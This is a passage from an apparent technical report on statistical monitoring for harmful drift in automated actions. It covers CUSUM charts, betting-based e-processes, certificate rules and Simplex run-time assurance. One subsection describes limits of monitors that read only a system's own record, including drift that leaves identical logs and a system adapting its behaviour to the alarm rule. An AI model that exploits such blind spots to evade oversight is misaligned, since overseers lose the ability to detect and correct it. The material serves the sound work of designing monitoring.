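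A CUSUM can also run on hourly counts. Suppose the program again makes 100 restarts an hour. Each hour, the chart adds the number of harmful restarts minus 4 to a running sum, which is reset to zero if it goes negative. The 4 is halfway between the 2 harmful restarts expected at a 2% rate and the 6 expected at a 6% rate. The chart raises an alarm when the sum reaches its limit.

| Chart | Mean time between false alarms | Mean delay at a 6% rate |
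|---|---|---|
| Hourly band, alarm at 7 harmful restarts | 10 days | 2.5 hours |
| CUSUM, limit 3 | 8 days | 2.1 hours |
| CUSUM, limit 4 | 28 days | 2.6 hours |
| CUSUM, limit 5 | 101 days | 3.1 hours |
| CUSUM, limit 6 | 372 days | 3.6 hours |

With a limit of 4, the CUSUM has about a third as many false alarms as the band and nearly the same delay. Each further step up in the limit cuts false alarms by a factor of about 3.6 and adds half an hour to the delay. That is 50 restarts, compared with 48 from Lorden's formula.

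These results assume that the engineer knows the new distribution, but in practice nobody knows in advance that the harm rate will rise to exactly 6%. A *generalized likelihood ratio* chart instead estimates, at every reading, the new rate and starting time that best explain the data. Veeravalli and Banerjee report that for a broad family of distributions this achieves the same log γ/D delay in the limit, whatever the new rate is. This takes more computation, because the chart has no simple recursion and must keep past readings. Versions that keep only a recent window need one long enough for the smallest change of interest.

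Dependence between readings is a more serious problem for the restart program. When the harm rate in the trials alternated every few days between 1% and 3%, as in the previous section, the hourly band gave nearly four times as many false alarms. The same pattern increases a CUSUM's false alarms far more, because the chart adds up the temporary excess hour after hour. With a limit of 6, false alarms come about every 6 days during the 3% periods and about every 12 days overall, some 30 times as often as the table indicates. A company should therefore test a CUSUM on its own past data before relying on a calculated run length. The theory also covers dependent readings, but the chart then needs a correct model of the dependence.

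### Choosing the limit from costs

The documentation of SAS, another statistics package, lists three main ways to design a CUSUM: from run lengths, from error probabilities, or from costs. For an automated action the costs matter most, and three quantities determine the choice. Let c be the extra harm per action during the delay, F the price of a needless suspension, and ρ the chance that harmful drift begins at any given action. If drift is rare, the mean cost per action is approximately

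F/γ + ρc(log γ)/D + a constant

The first term is the cost of false alarms and the second is the cost of delay. The constant contains the part of the delay that Lorden's formula gets wrong, and it has little effect on the choice because it hardly changes with γ. Setting the derivative with respect to γ to zero gives the best mean time between false alarms:

γ = FD/(ρc)

False alarms should be rarer if suspension is expensive, and the chart should be more sensitive if drift is common or does more harm.

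With all harm measured in harmful restarts, c is 0.06 − 0.02 = 0.04 at a 6% rate. This example assumes that a needless suspension does as much harm as one harmful restart, because servers wait longer for repair, and that harmful drift begins once a year, or once in 876,000 restarts. The best γ is 1 × 0.0267 × 876,000/0.04, or about 585,000 restarts, which take 244 days. The hourly CUSUM comes closest to this γ with a limit of 5 or 6.

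| CUSUM limit | False alarms a year | Extra harmful restarts a year from delay | Total yearly cost | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 45.0 | 8.5 | 53.5 | 98% |
| 4 | 13.0 | 10.4 | 23.4 | 93% |
| 5 | 3.6 | 12.4 | 16.0 | 78% |
| 6 | 1.0 | 14.4 | 15.4 | 50% |

A limit of 7 would cost slightly more than 6. The total cost hardly differs between 5 and 6, so a rough estimate of F is good enough here. If drift began ten times a year, the best limit would be 4.

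The formula also gives the number of false alarms per real change at the best setting, which is 1/(ργ) = c/(FD). This number doesn't depend on how often drift occurs, and in the restart example it equals 1.5/F. If a needless suspension does less harm than 1.5 harmful restarts, most alarms are false under the best policy. A company that judges its monitoring by the share of alarms that were justified could therefore set the limit too high. But F must include all the harm from a false alarm, including the risk that engineers who have seen many of them will be slow to act on a real one.

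### Why most alarms can be false

A low chance of a false alarm in any one hour doesn't mean that an alarm is probably real. By Bayes' rule, the probability of drift given an alarm is

P(drift | alarm) = P(alarm | drift)P(drift) / [P(alarm | drift)P(drift) + P(alarm | no drift)P(no drift)]

Take the hourly band, which raises an alarm in 39% of hours at a 6% harm rate and in 0.41% of hours at 2%. If harmful drift begins once a year and lasts until the band detects it 2.5 hours later, it is present in 2.5 of 8,760 hours, or 0.029%. The probability that an alarm is real is then

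0.39 × 0.00029 / (0.39 × 0.00029 + 0.0041 × 0.9997) = 2.7%

The company would suspend restarts about 36 times a year because of false alarms and once because of real drift. The alarm is still informative, since drift is more than ninety times as likely after an alarm as before it, but the initial probability was very low.

Albert Shiryaev built this reasoning into the detector itself. As Veeravalli and Banerjee explain, his method updates the probability p that a change has already happened. If ρ is now the chance that a change begins in any one hour, and L is the likelihood ratio of the latest hour's data, the update is

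q = p + (1−p)ρ

new p = qL / (qL + 1 − q)

The first line allows for a change since the last update, and the second applies Bayes' rule. An hour with exactly seven harmful restarts in 100 is 45 times as likely at a 6% rate as at 2%, so L = 45. If drift begins once a year and p starts at zero, one such hour raises p to only 0.5%. A second in a row raises it to 19%, and a third to 92%.

Shiryaev proved that the best rule is to raise an alarm when p reaches a fixed level, provided that the chance of a change, ρ, is the same at every step and the distributions are known. With a level of 90%, at most 10% of alarms will be false. The right level depends on how harmful a false alarm is relative to one more step of delay, the same trade-off as in the cost calculation above. Veeravalli and Banerjee note that in most applications nobody knows how often changes occur, which is why the charts without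 a prior probability remain useful. A company can still try several plausible values of ρ and see how much its conclusion changes.

When a metric provides little information about the change, L stays close to 1 and p rises only because time passes. Veeravalli and Banerjee find that a rule that ignores the data and stops on a date set in advance then does about as well as any other. This would apply to the restart program if the relation between symptoms and faults drifted and the company charted only symptoms. If such drift occurs once a year on average, the probability that it has already happened passes 50% after about eight months. A permission that expires on a fixed date can therefore be a sensible response to poor data.

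### Many metrics at once

A three-sigma band checked once a minute gives about 4 false alarms a day for a single metric (1,440 × 0.0027). A company that watches 100 unrelated metrics would get about 390 a day. According to the textbook chapter, adding more alarm rules to a chart, such as an alarm after a run of readings on one side of the centre, greatly shortens the time between false alarms.

Widening every band from 3 to 4.2 standard deviations can bring 100 metrics back to 4 false alarms a day in total, but it raises the mean time to detect a one-sigma shift from 44 minutes to about 24 hours. With CUSUM charts, a hundredfold reduction in false alarms adds only log(100)/0.5, or about 9, readings to the delay, which grows from about 10 minutes to about 20. For the restart program's harm rate, the same reduction would add 172 restarts to the delay, about 10 of them harmful.

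Another way to reduce false alarms is to wait for two violations in a row. If readings are independent, a single metric then gives a false alarm about every 95 days. A three-sigma shift takes 6 minutes to detect instead of 2, which may be acceptable, but a one-sigma shift takes about 33 hours. Waiting also reduces false alarms much less if readings are correlated, because one chance excursion can then last several minutes. Burn-rate alerts (covered in the section on large software services) require violations over both a long and a short period.

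Averaging works better for small, lasting shifts. If the company checks hourly means instead of single readings, each metric gives a false alarm about every 15 days. The mean of 60 independent readings has a standard deviation 7.7 times smaller than that of a single reading, so a one-sigma shift is almost certain to show up in the first full hour. However, a sudden large fault can go unnoticed for up to an hour, whereas a band on single readings would detect it within a minute or two. Lucas and Saccucci describe another limit in chemical processes, where some of the variation affects a whole sample at once, so taking more measurements per sample does not reduce it.

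The company can also combine metrics into one chart. Several published multistream methods do this, and *Generalized Stochastic Approximation of the Log-Likelihood Ratio for Robust Sequential Change-Point Detection* (2026) names those of Yajun Mei (2010) and of Yao Xie and David Siegmund (2013). The advantage depends on how many metrics a fault affects. If a fault shifts ten independent metrics by one standard deviation each, their divergences add up to 5 nats per reading, and reducing false alarms tenfold adds about half a reading of delay instead of 4.6. But if the fault shifts only one metric out of 100 and the chart monitors their plain sum, the divergence falls to 0.005 nats and the same reduction adds 460 readings of delay.

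Leaving out a metric that carries no information about harm does not delay detection, because the metric could only have added false alarms. But it is hard to know which metrics can be left out, since one that has never moved during past faults may be the only one to move in the next.

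## Tests that separate harmful drift from harmless drift

The CUSUM chart in the previous section compares the harm rate with the 2% from the trials, so it also reacts to changes that the company permits. With an alarm limit of 6, it raises an alarm after about 16 hours on average even if the rate rises only to 4%. To ignore harmless drift, a test must check whether the rate has passed the 5% limit.

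### Why repeated ordinary tests raise too many false alarms

An ordinary significance test is designed for a fixed amount of data, tested once. Monitoring software repeats the test as data arrive, and each repetition is another chance of a false alarm. If the readings are normally distributed and nothing has changed, a two-sided test at the 5% level, repeated after every equal-sized batch, has a 14% chance of giving a false alarm by the fifth batch, 19% by the tenth and 25% by the twentieth. If the test is repeated forever, a false alarm is certain.

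Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, demonstrated the problem with checking an ordinary confidence bound repeatedly. They simulated yes-or-no outcomes with a true rate of 60% and calculated a lower bound that should exceed the true rate only 10% of the time. The bound met that standard when they checked it once, at a sample size fixed in advance. When they checked it at 100 sample sizes between 20 and 1,000, the share of runs in which it exceeded the true rate at least once soon passed 10%.

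One fix is to divide the permitted error δ among the tests, for example by giving the i-th test 6δ/(π²i²). These shares add up to δ, but if δ is 5%, the hundredth test gets only about three in a million. The correction is valid but stricter than necessary, because successive tests use nearly the same data and tend to make the same errors. In the simulation, bounds corrected this way were looser than bounds based on betting.

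### Betting against the safety limit

Imagine a gambler who starts with 1 euro and bets before every restart that it will do harm. She gets odds of 19 to 1, which are fair if 5% of restarts do harm, and each time she stakes a nineteenth of her money. A harmful restart doubles her money, and a harmless one costs her the stake. At a harm rate of 5%, each bet multiplies her money on average by

0.05 × 2 + 0.95 × 18/19 = 1

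At any lower rate, she loses money on average. So if she becomes rich, the rate is probably above 5%.

Ville's inequality implies that if the rate is at most 5%, the probability that her money ever reaches 1/δ euros is at most δ. To see why, suppose she stops when she has 20 euros. No stopping rule can raise her expected money above the 1 euro she started with, so the probability p of reaching 20 euros must satisfy 20p ≤ 1. A company that raises an alarm at 20 euros therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false one. The test is *anytime-valid*, meaning this guarantee holds however often the company looks at the data and whenever it stops.

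If 10 of the first 100 restarts do harm, the gambler has 2¹⁰ × (18/19)⁹⁰ = 7.9 euros. At a steady 10% rate, she reaches 20 euros after roughly 150 restarts. But at 6%, the same stake is too large, and her money shrinks by about 0.9% per restart even though the rate is above the limit. The best stake for a 6% rate is 1/95 of her money. With that stake, her money grows by only 0.1% per restart and takes about 3,000 restarts, or 30 hours, to reach 20 euros. Because she doesn't know the true rate, she can divide her money among several stakes or adjust each stake to the outcomes so far.

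The gambler's money is an example of an *e-process*, a quantity that never goes below zero and whose expected value is at most 1 at any stopping time if the hypothesis under test is true. To estimate the harm rate, the company can run one such process for every candidate rate m:

K(t, m) = Π [1 + λ(i)(Z(i) − m)]

The product runs over the first t restarts. Z(i) is 1 if restart i did harm and 0 if not. λ(i) is the size of the bet, which the gambler must choose before the outcome and keep between 0 and 1/m. Rates for which K has stayed below 1/δ remain plausible, and the smallest of them is a lower confidence bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, this bound never rises above the true rate. Bounds that hold at all times together form a *confidence sequence*. Betting that restarts will be harmless gives an upper bound, which can serve as a safety certificate (covered in the next section).

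### A test with a tolerance

Podkopaev and Ramdas use confidence sequences to test whether a deployed model has become worse by more than an agreed amount. They define its risk R as its expected loss. For the restart program, the loss is 1 for a harmful restart and 0 for a harmless one, so the risk is the harm rate. The hypotheses are

H₀: R_T ≤ R_S + ε (drift is absent or harmless)

H₁: R_T > R_S + ε (drift is harmful)

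R_S is the risk under the original, or source, conditions, R_T is the risk under current, or target, conditions, and ε is the tolerance. Nobody knows either risk exactly, so the method uses two bounds. U_S is an upper bound on the source risk, calculated once from the original test data, with error probability δ_S. L_T(t) is an anytime-valid lower bound on the target risk after t new observations, with error probability δ_T. The software raises an alarm as soon as

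L_T(t) > U_S + ε

If drift is harmless, the test can raise an alarm only if at least one of the bounds is wrong, so the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most δ_S + δ_T. The guarantee requires independent observations and a loss with a known maximum, but it holds for any kind of drift.

The choice of U_S matters a great deal when harm is rare. Suppose 20 of the company's 1,000 trial restarts were harmful, and it sets a tolerance of three percentage points and a δ_S of 2.5%. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for any loss between 0 and 1, gives a U_S of 6.3%, so the test would raise an alarm only after showing that the rate was above 9.3%. An exact binomial calculation lowers U_S to 3.1% and the threshold to 6.1%, but the test could still run for years at a 6% rate without an alarm. The method also works with a fixed threshold, so the company should use the 5% limit it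 has already set, which avoids the uncertainty about the trials.

For conditions that keep changing, Podkopaev and Ramdas test the *running risk*, which is the average risk over all observations so far. The betting bound assumes a constant mean, so they replace it with another confidence sequence, the conjugate-mixture empirical-Bernstein bound. But the running risk can be slow to reflect a recent increase in harm. If the restart program runs for a month at a 2% harm rate and then at 6%, its average doesn't pass 5% until three months after the change. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) instead uses betting to test the risk at each moment.

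Another solution is to start a new test at every observation and raise an alarm when any test rejects H₀. By a result of Lorden's, the mean time between false alarms is then at least 1/δ observations. With δ at 5%, the guaranteed mean is only 20 observations, so the company would need a much smaller δ. Like any control chart, this method eventually raises a false alarm.

The main simulation used a classifier that separated two overlapping groups. Group 1 made up 25% of the source data, and the tolerance was a rise in error of five percentage points. Podkopaev and Ramdas varied group 1's share from 10% to 90%, drew up to 2,000 new cases at each share and repeated this 250 times. By their formula, the classifier's error is 12.7% at the original share and rises by more than five points once the share passes about 44%. But U_S, based on 1,000 cases, was about 2.5 points above the estimated source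 error, so the test could reliably detect harm only at shares above about 53%. Tighter bounds gave earlier alarms, and the betting bounds performed best of those they compared.

They also tested image classifiers on artificially corrupted pictures. With handwritten digits and a tolerance of ten points, clean images caused no loss of performance, and only images that had been moved within the frame were consistently harmful. This is arguably the mildest of the corruptions to a human eye, but five retrained networks gave the same result. In a test with photographs, the model produced a set of possible labels, and the tolerance was a five-point fall in how often the set contained the right one. Of three densities of fog, only the thickest was consistently harmful. A chart of the images alone might have reacted to every corruption. But the experiments had a true label for every image, which is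 a much easier situation than most companies face.

### Tests for any change in the data

A *conformal test martingale* also uses betting, but against the hypothesis that the data are exchangeable (equally likely in any order). The software scores each case by how well it fits the model's prediction, for instance by the size of the prediction error, and ranks the new score among all scores so far. If the data are exchangeable, every rank is equally likely. The gambler bets that some ranks are more likely than others, and the software raises an alarm when her money reaches 1/δ.

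In *Retrain or not retrain* (2021), Vladimir Vovk and co-authors propose retraining a model when such a martingale passes a threshold. In one of their tests on wine-quality data, three martingales began to climb steeply soon after the change and reached about 10⁷⁰. They grew fastest with the neural network, whose accuracy fell most after the change, so in this case a stronger signal did correspond to greater harm. *Inductive Conformal Martingales for Change-Point Detection* (2017) notes that the method also avoids CUSUM's strong assumptions about the distributions before and after a change.

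Podkopaev and Ramdas found that the signal doesn't always reflect the harm. They ran conformal test martingales 50 times in each of five versions of their two-group simulation:

| Share of group 1 | Drift | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 75% from the first observation | Harmful | Not detected |
| 25% for 100 observations, then 75% | Harmful | Detected in a small fraction of runs |
| Slow rise from 10% to 45% | Harmless | Weak signal |
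| Slow rise from 50% to 85% | Harmful | Weak signal, similar to the harmless case |
| Rise from 10% to 90% in large steps | Harmful | Detected consistently |

The first row follows from the hypothesis, because data that have been bad from the start are still exchangeable. The method compares new observations only with earlier ones in the same stream, so a company could reduce this problem by feeding in the trial data first. Podkopaev and Ramdas also used a simple betting scheme, and a better one might detect slow drift sooner. But no scheme could make a test of exchangeability ignore changes that stay below the company's 5% limit, since a rise from 2% to 4% also violates exchangeability. After a change, the gambler's money can start to shrink as the new conditions become normal, much as a rolling band adjusts to a change.

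Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, designed a method that can test against a chosen limit and that controls the average run length. Imagine that a new gambler with 1 euro joins before every restart, and that all the gamblers stake the same fraction of their money. If a restart multiplies each gambler's money by g(t), their total is

M(t) = g(t) × [M(t−1) + 1]

The software raises an alarm when M(t) reaches A. As long as the harm rate is at most 5%, the gamblers' expected total never exceeds the amount they have brought in, 1 euro per restart, so on average they need at least A restarts to reach A euros. This guarantee does not require false alarms to be rare, unlike Lorden's log γ/D formula for delay, which is an approximation for that case. The review *Sequential change-point detection* (2022) explains that each e-process covers one possible starting time for the change,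 and that a mixture of e-detectors covers changes of unknown size.

If the company sets A at 876,000, the number of restarts in a year, false alarms come at least a year apart on average even at a harm rate of exactly 5%. The table compares this e-detector with the CUSUM, using the best stake for each harmful rate.

| Mean time to an alarm | Rate rises to 4% | Rate rises to 6% | Rate rises to 10% |
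|---|---|---|---|
| CUSUM against 2%, limit 6 | 16 hours | 3.6 hours | 1.5 hours |
| E-detector against 5% | More than a year | 2.6 days | 4.5 hours |

The e-detector ignores the permitted rise to 4% but takes far longer to detect the rise to 6%, because 5% and 6% are hard to tell apart. Each restart provides about 1/27 as much evidence for 6% over 5% as for 6% over 2%. During the delay, about 60 more restarts do harm than would at a 5% rate. If a company considers that too many, it can test against a rate below its true limit and accept some alarms for permitted drift.

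### When outcome labels are late or missing

All of these tests on the harm rate need outcome labels. Late labels don't increase the chance of a false alarm, but each day of delay allows another 2,400 restarts before an alarm. If engineers can investigate only a random tenth of restarts, the false-alarm guarantee still holds, but the single betting test that needed 3,000 restarts at a 6% harm rate now needs 30,000, or about 12 days. The tenth must be chosen at random because if engineers mainly investigate servers whose users complain, the labelled restarts will have a higher harm rate than the rest.

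Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, tried to do without new labels altogether. They trained a second model to predict the first model's error from its input. The predictions were poor, explaining less than 30% of the variation in error, so the researchers did not average them. Instead, they used labelled source data to choose a threshold above which a prediction flags a case as a likely large error. They required fewer than 20% of flagged cases to be false discoveries and, within that constraint, chose the threshold that caught the most large errors. After deployment, the software calculates

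share of cases flagged now − share falsely flagged in the source data − allowance for sampling error

This is a lower bound on the current share of large errors, as long as the share of falsely flagged cases has not risen since. The basic version of the test raises an alarm when this lower bound exceeds an upper bound on the original share of large errors plus a tolerance. Under that assumption, it has the same kind of false-alarm guarantee as the test with labels. The experiments mostly used a more sensitive version, which compares only the large errors that the second model catches.

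In the largest test on natural drift, Amoukou and colleagues trained an income classifier for each US state on census data from 2014 and applied it to other states and later years. Their method detected 48% of harmful shifts, and 1.9% of its alarms were false. Averaging the predicted errors detected 1% of harmful shifts. On artificial shifts in four other datasets, their method detected 83%, and 11% of its alarms were false, while averaging detected 67%, and 41% of its alarms were false. However, the researchers judged each method against a version of itself that had the true errors, so the two methods' figures are based on different sets of shifts. The key assumption held only about half the time, although the violations were often smaller than one percentage point.

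This approach could cause a false alarm in the restart program. Suppose the second model flags every slow-writing server. In the trials, these servers made up 10% of cases and restarts harmed 11% of them, so false flags made up 8.9% of all cases. If slow writers double to 20% of cases, the true harm rate rises to 3%, which is within the limit. But the calculation gives 20% − 8.9% = 11.1% before the allowance for sampling error, and that result can trigger an alarm. The calibration step would have rejected this model because 89% of its flags are false. The company would need symptoms that predict harm far more accurately.

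Missing harmful drift is harder to prevent than raising a false alarm. If failing disks spread among unresponsive servers, as in the earlier example of drift in the relation, the harm rate rises to 6% while the symptoms stay the same. The share of flagged cases doesn't change, so the method raises no alarm. Its assumption still holds, and so does its guarantee, which limits false alarms but doesn't ensure detection.

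A few true labels can correct for this. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine a small labelled sample with predicted labels for many other cases:

estimated risk = η × (mean predicted loss, unlabelled cases) + mean of (true loss − η × predicted loss), labelled cases

The weight η determines how much the estimate relies on the predictions. The second term removes their bias, so the estimate is right on average even if the predictions are bad, as long as the software sets η before it receives the new data. Suppose a proxy metric flags 4% of the restarts that engineers haven't investigated. Among 240 randomly chosen restarts, engineers find 14 harmful ones and the proxy flags 9. With η = 1, the estimate is 4% + (14 − 9)/240 = 6.1%. The correction adds the harm that the proxy missed, such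 as servers that respond promptly but have damaged data.

In an image-classification test with 1 labelled and 15 unlabelled images per step, the true risk passed the threshold at step 600. Prediction-powered monitoring raised an alarm at about step 760, and the same kind of test using only true labels did so at about step 800. An unsupervised method raised no alarm in the period. In a test on a language model that answered questions, the risk passed the threshold at step 280. Prediction-powered monitoring raised an alarm at about step 500, and the test using only true labels did so at about step 530. When GPT-4.1 supplied the predicted labels and η was adjusted automatically, the alarm came at step 450. These gains are useful but modest. Zhang and colleagues used a 25% error budget unless they stated otherwise, which would be high for a company that suspends an action at every alarm.

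The guarantee holds even when the predictions are poor, but the test can then be slower than one that doesn't use them. With η = 1, the estimate can range from −1 to 2 instead of 0 to 1, and the bound must allow for this wider range. Zhang and colleagues show that the method helps only if the predictions reduce the variance enough to compensate. The guarantee requires the labelled cases to come from the same distribution as the unlabelled ones, so the estimate is too low if badly damaged servers never report their outcomes.

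### Monitors that read only the system's own record

In *The Ineliminable Anchor*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that some drift cannot be ruled out from a system's internal record, meaning all the inputs, states, outputs and logs available to it. They use "drift" to mean a departure from the goal the system's owner authorized, but their reasoning applies equally to harm.

Li and colleagues' proof assumes that two runs can leave identical records even though only one has drifted, and that the monitor's verdict depends only on the record. The monitor must then give the same verdict on both runs, so it is wrong about one. Adding more monitors that read the same record would not help. They give the example of a coding agent that updates a service through an alias. If, without the agent's knowledge, the alias points to a different service that returns the same responses, the agent's record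 doesn't reveal the error, but authenticated information about the service's identity would.

The proof is valid, but it applies to a deployment only if its premises hold there. Li and colleagues say that the first premise must be established case by case. It holds for the restart program if a restart can damage data without leaving a trace in the logs. If the program compared checksums of the stored data before and after each restart, the damage would appear in the logs and the premise would fail. The second premise fails if the monitor also uses findings from engineers who inspect the servers directly.

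The conclusion rules out only a monitor that is right about every possible run. Statistical tests allow for some errors, but similar reasoning limits them too. If drift leaves the distribution of records unchanged, an alarm is equally likely with and without it, so a monitor with a 5% chance of a false alarm misses the drift 95% of the time. A monitor without labels therefore cannot detect drift better than chance when the relation between symptoms and faults changes but the distribution of symptoms doesn't. The guarantees in this section cover changing conditions, but not a system that adapts its behaviour to the alarm rule.

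Li and colleagues leave a large role for statistical monitoring. It can detect anomalies that alter the record, and it can give useful guarantees about narrower kinds of drift when reference labels, a sampling design or suitable assumptions are available. But the labels must add information from outside the record. If the restart program used its own logs to label each restart as harmful or harmless, the labels would miss any damage the logs didn't record. Even a small number of independent inspections helps. If engineers inspected 24 randomly chosen restarts a day, one in a hundred, the betting test would detect a harm rate of 10% in about six days.

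## Rules for turning an alarm into a change of permission

An alarm affects a program's permission to act only if a rule connects the two. The rule must also specify what happens when the data are inconclusive, because a company often cannot show either that an action has become too harmful or that it is still safe.

### Two burdens of proof

Under an *alarm rule*, permission lasts until the data show too much harm. The restart program loses permission when the lower confidence bound on its harm rate is above 5%. Under a *certificate rule*, permission lapses unless the data keep showing that the action is safe. To keep permission for the restart program, the company must hold a *safety certificate*, which is an upper confidence bound on the current harm rate that lies below 5%.

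Suppose 8 of the latest 200 restarts did harm, which is 4%. For a single look at the data, the one-sided 95% bounds are about 2% and 7%. The alarm rule allows restarts to continue because the lower bound is below 5%, but the certificate rule stops them because the upper bound is above 5%. In a sample of 200, the certificate rule stops the program at 5 harmful restarts and the alarm rule at 16, so the two rules give different results for every count from 5 to 15. The table gives the chance that one check of 200 restarts leads to suspension.

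| True harm rate | Alarm rule | Certificate rule |
|---|---|---|
| 2% (as in the trials) | Almost never | 37% |
| 4% (within the limit) | 0.7% | 90% |
| 6% (harmful drift) | 15% | 99% |
| 10% | 86% | Almost always |

More data reduce both kinds of error. Suppose the company checks the certificate after every 1,000 restarts, which take ten hours, and renews it if at most 38 did harm. A program with a 2% harm rate would lose its permission less than once in ten years. If the rate rose to 6% at the start of a block, permission would almost certainly end ten hours later, whereas the e-detector in the previous section took 2.6 days. But a program with a 4% harm rate, which the company is willing to accept, would fail 59% of the checks. The certificate rule works best when outcomes are plentiful and the usual harm rate is well below the limit.

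These bounds hold only for a sample size fixed in advance. To check continuously, the company can use the betting method with a gambler who bets that restarts will be harmless. It certifies a harm rate below 5% once she has turned 1 euro into 20. This takes about 250 restarts if the true rate is 2%, but about 2,700 if it is 4%, even with the best stake. After 8 harmful restarts in 200, a gambler who bets on a 2% rate has 26 cents of her euro left. A certificate also needs an expiry date, because it describes past restarts and conditions may have changed since.

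Some recent proposals favour the certificate rule. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) would permit a learned controller's high-performance behaviour only while the assumptions behind it still hold. *ARC-2* (Eide and Holt, 2026), a framework for supervising autonomous robots, also requires a robot to demonstrate that it still performs within certified limits, but reduces its authority only after a confirmed deviation crosses a threshold. If the data are inconclusive, the robot keeps its authority, as it would under an alarm rule.

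### Reversible and irreversible actions

The better rule depends on which mistake does more damage. If every harm rate was equally plausible beforehand, then after 8 harmful restarts in 200 there is a 32% chance that the true rate is above the 5% limit. Suspending restarts then does less harm on average if continuing them when the rate is above the limit is more than about twice as bad as suspending them needlessly (0.68/0.32).

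The two rules correspond to much more extreme ratios. The alarm rule suspends the action only when the chance of excessive harm reaches about 95%, which makes sense if a needless suspension is 19 times as bad as continuing an excessively harmful action. The certificate rule suspends it once that chance passes about 5%, which makes sense if the reverse is true.

An alarm rule therefore suits actions that software can quickly undo, such as moving traffic to another route, while a certificate rule suits irreversible ones, such as deleting data. The company could apply the alarm rule to web servers that store nothing and the certificate rule to database servers. *ClinGuard* (Wu, Nagori and colleagues, 2026), a framework for software that arranges patients' referrals and discharges, similarly requires higher confidence for irreversible or high-risk actions, such as changes to medication, than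 for drafts of administrative documents.

### Simplex and run-time assurance

Control engineers had a comparable arrangement long before these proposals. Sha described the *Simplex architecture* in 2001 and restated it in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (2008). It combines a simple controller that engineers can fully verify with a complex one that nobody can fully verify.

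His introductory example is sorting a list. Engineers have proved that a slow program sorts correctly but cannot verify a faster one. The system allows the fast program only to rearrange the list, gives it a time limit and checks the result. If the result is late or out of order, the slow program sorts the list instead, so the output is always correct and usually fast.

An aircraft's computer often cannot check whether a steering command is correct, but it can check whether the aircraft would remain stable afterwards. Simplex rejects any command that might lead to instability and accepts all others without confirming that they are correct. The complex controller must therefore meet a strict standard of proof for safety, but not for performance. Sha cites the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated normal controller and a secondary one based on the older 747. The normal controller should keep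 the aircraft within the range of conditions in which the secondary one can keep it stable.

The simple controller must run on time, work despite the faults that the designers have considered, and be immune to faults in the complex controller. The last condition matters for the restart program too, because if a bad restart can disable the system that calls engineers, the fallback may fail when the company needs it.

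*Run-time assurance* is the broader name for a monitor that can override an unverified controller, which may be a person. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a May 2016 incident in which a student pilot fainted during a hard turn in an F-16. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system then levelled the wings and pulled up at less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

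Such a monitor has to act before the aircraft or vehicle breaks a safety limit. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour. It hasn't hit anything yet, but no braking can save it. If the brakes can slow a car by at most a, it is safe at speed v and distance d only while

v² ≤ 2ad

The company likewise has to suspend automatic restarts while engineers can still take over. Once a network failure has tripled the number of faulty servers, engineers may no longer be able to do so.

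The backup also limits the main controller's freedom. Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, let a robot switch among several verified backups, which enlarges the region where its main controller may operate. The system remained safe when they injected faults. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, replace advance verification of the backup with checks during operation, and prove that the combination is safe.

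These guarantees depend on a model of how the machine moves. Hobbs and colleagues warn that the guarantees become invalid if the real system deviates significantly from the model, so drift can undermine them too. The restart program has no such model, because nothing reliably predicts whether a particular restart will damage data. It can use a monitor and a tested fallback, as Simplex does, but it still needs outcome statistics.

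### Graded responses

Suspension is one possible response to an alarm. Most alarms can be false even when a company sets its limit well (see the section on control charts). Eide and Holt conclude that alarms which are often false should trigger responses that cause little disruption. Trading halts and safety performance indicators also tie predetermined responses to a metric (see the section on laws, market rules and standards).

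| Response | When it fits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| More sampling | Weak evidence, modest harm | Prevents no harm by itself |
| Lower rate | Weak evidence, late outcome labels | Can delay detection |
| Narrower scope | Harm concentrated in one kind of case | Fails if the software can't identify those cases |
| Human approval | Inconclusive evidence, serious harm | Takes reviewers' time |
| Suspension | Strong evidence, or any sign of catastrophic harm | Depends on the fallback |
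| Rollback | Reversible damage, or a faulty new version | Can't undo every kind of harm |

Lowering the restart rate doesn't reduce the number of harmful restarts before the alarm if engineers learn each outcome at once, because a chart needs the same number of restarts to detect drift whether they take one hour or ten. The lower rate helps much more when outcomes arrive late. With a one-day delay, the program makes 2,400 restarts before engineers learn the first outcome. If 6% of them do harm, that is 96 more harmful restarts than expected from the trials. At a tenth of the usual restart rate, the excess is about 10.

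Human approval can take a lot of staff time. If each decision takes six minutes, approving 100 restarts an hour would occupy ten engineers full time. Requiring approval only for slow-writing servers, which made up 10% of cases in the trials, would occupy one. Dai and colleagues therefore include reviewers' workload among the quantities to balance when setting thresholds, along with missed detections, false alarms and delay.

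Rollback can mean reinstalling an earlier version of a program or undoing the effects of its actions. Reinstalling doesn't help the company in the example, because the drift came from a change in conditions rather than in the program. To undo the program's effects, engineers can use the CUSUM chart's estimate of when the change began to decide which servers' data to restore.

The size of the harm can matter more than its frequency. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for validating AI agents, gives a made-up example, with illustrative thresholds, of a system that calls for human help if more than 2% of its recent recommendations are unsafe. The system also blocks any single recommendation that breaks a hard limit, whatever the overall rate. The percentage threshold would be unreliable over a short window. One unsafe recommendation in 25 is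 already 4%, so even if the true rate were only 1%, about 22% of such windows would trigger a call for help.

Eide and Holt distinguish four levels of trigger for robots:

- Breaking an absolute limit, such as the permitted force, starts a safe shutdown procedure at once.
- An extreme loss of one ability, such as recognizing people, narrows the robot's permission and requires a new evaluation.
- A large, fast and simultaneous deterioration in several subsystems starts *staged revocation*. Permission first narrows while evaluators re-examine the robot. It is suspended if the deterioration continues, and revoked if only retraining or new hardware can fix the problem.
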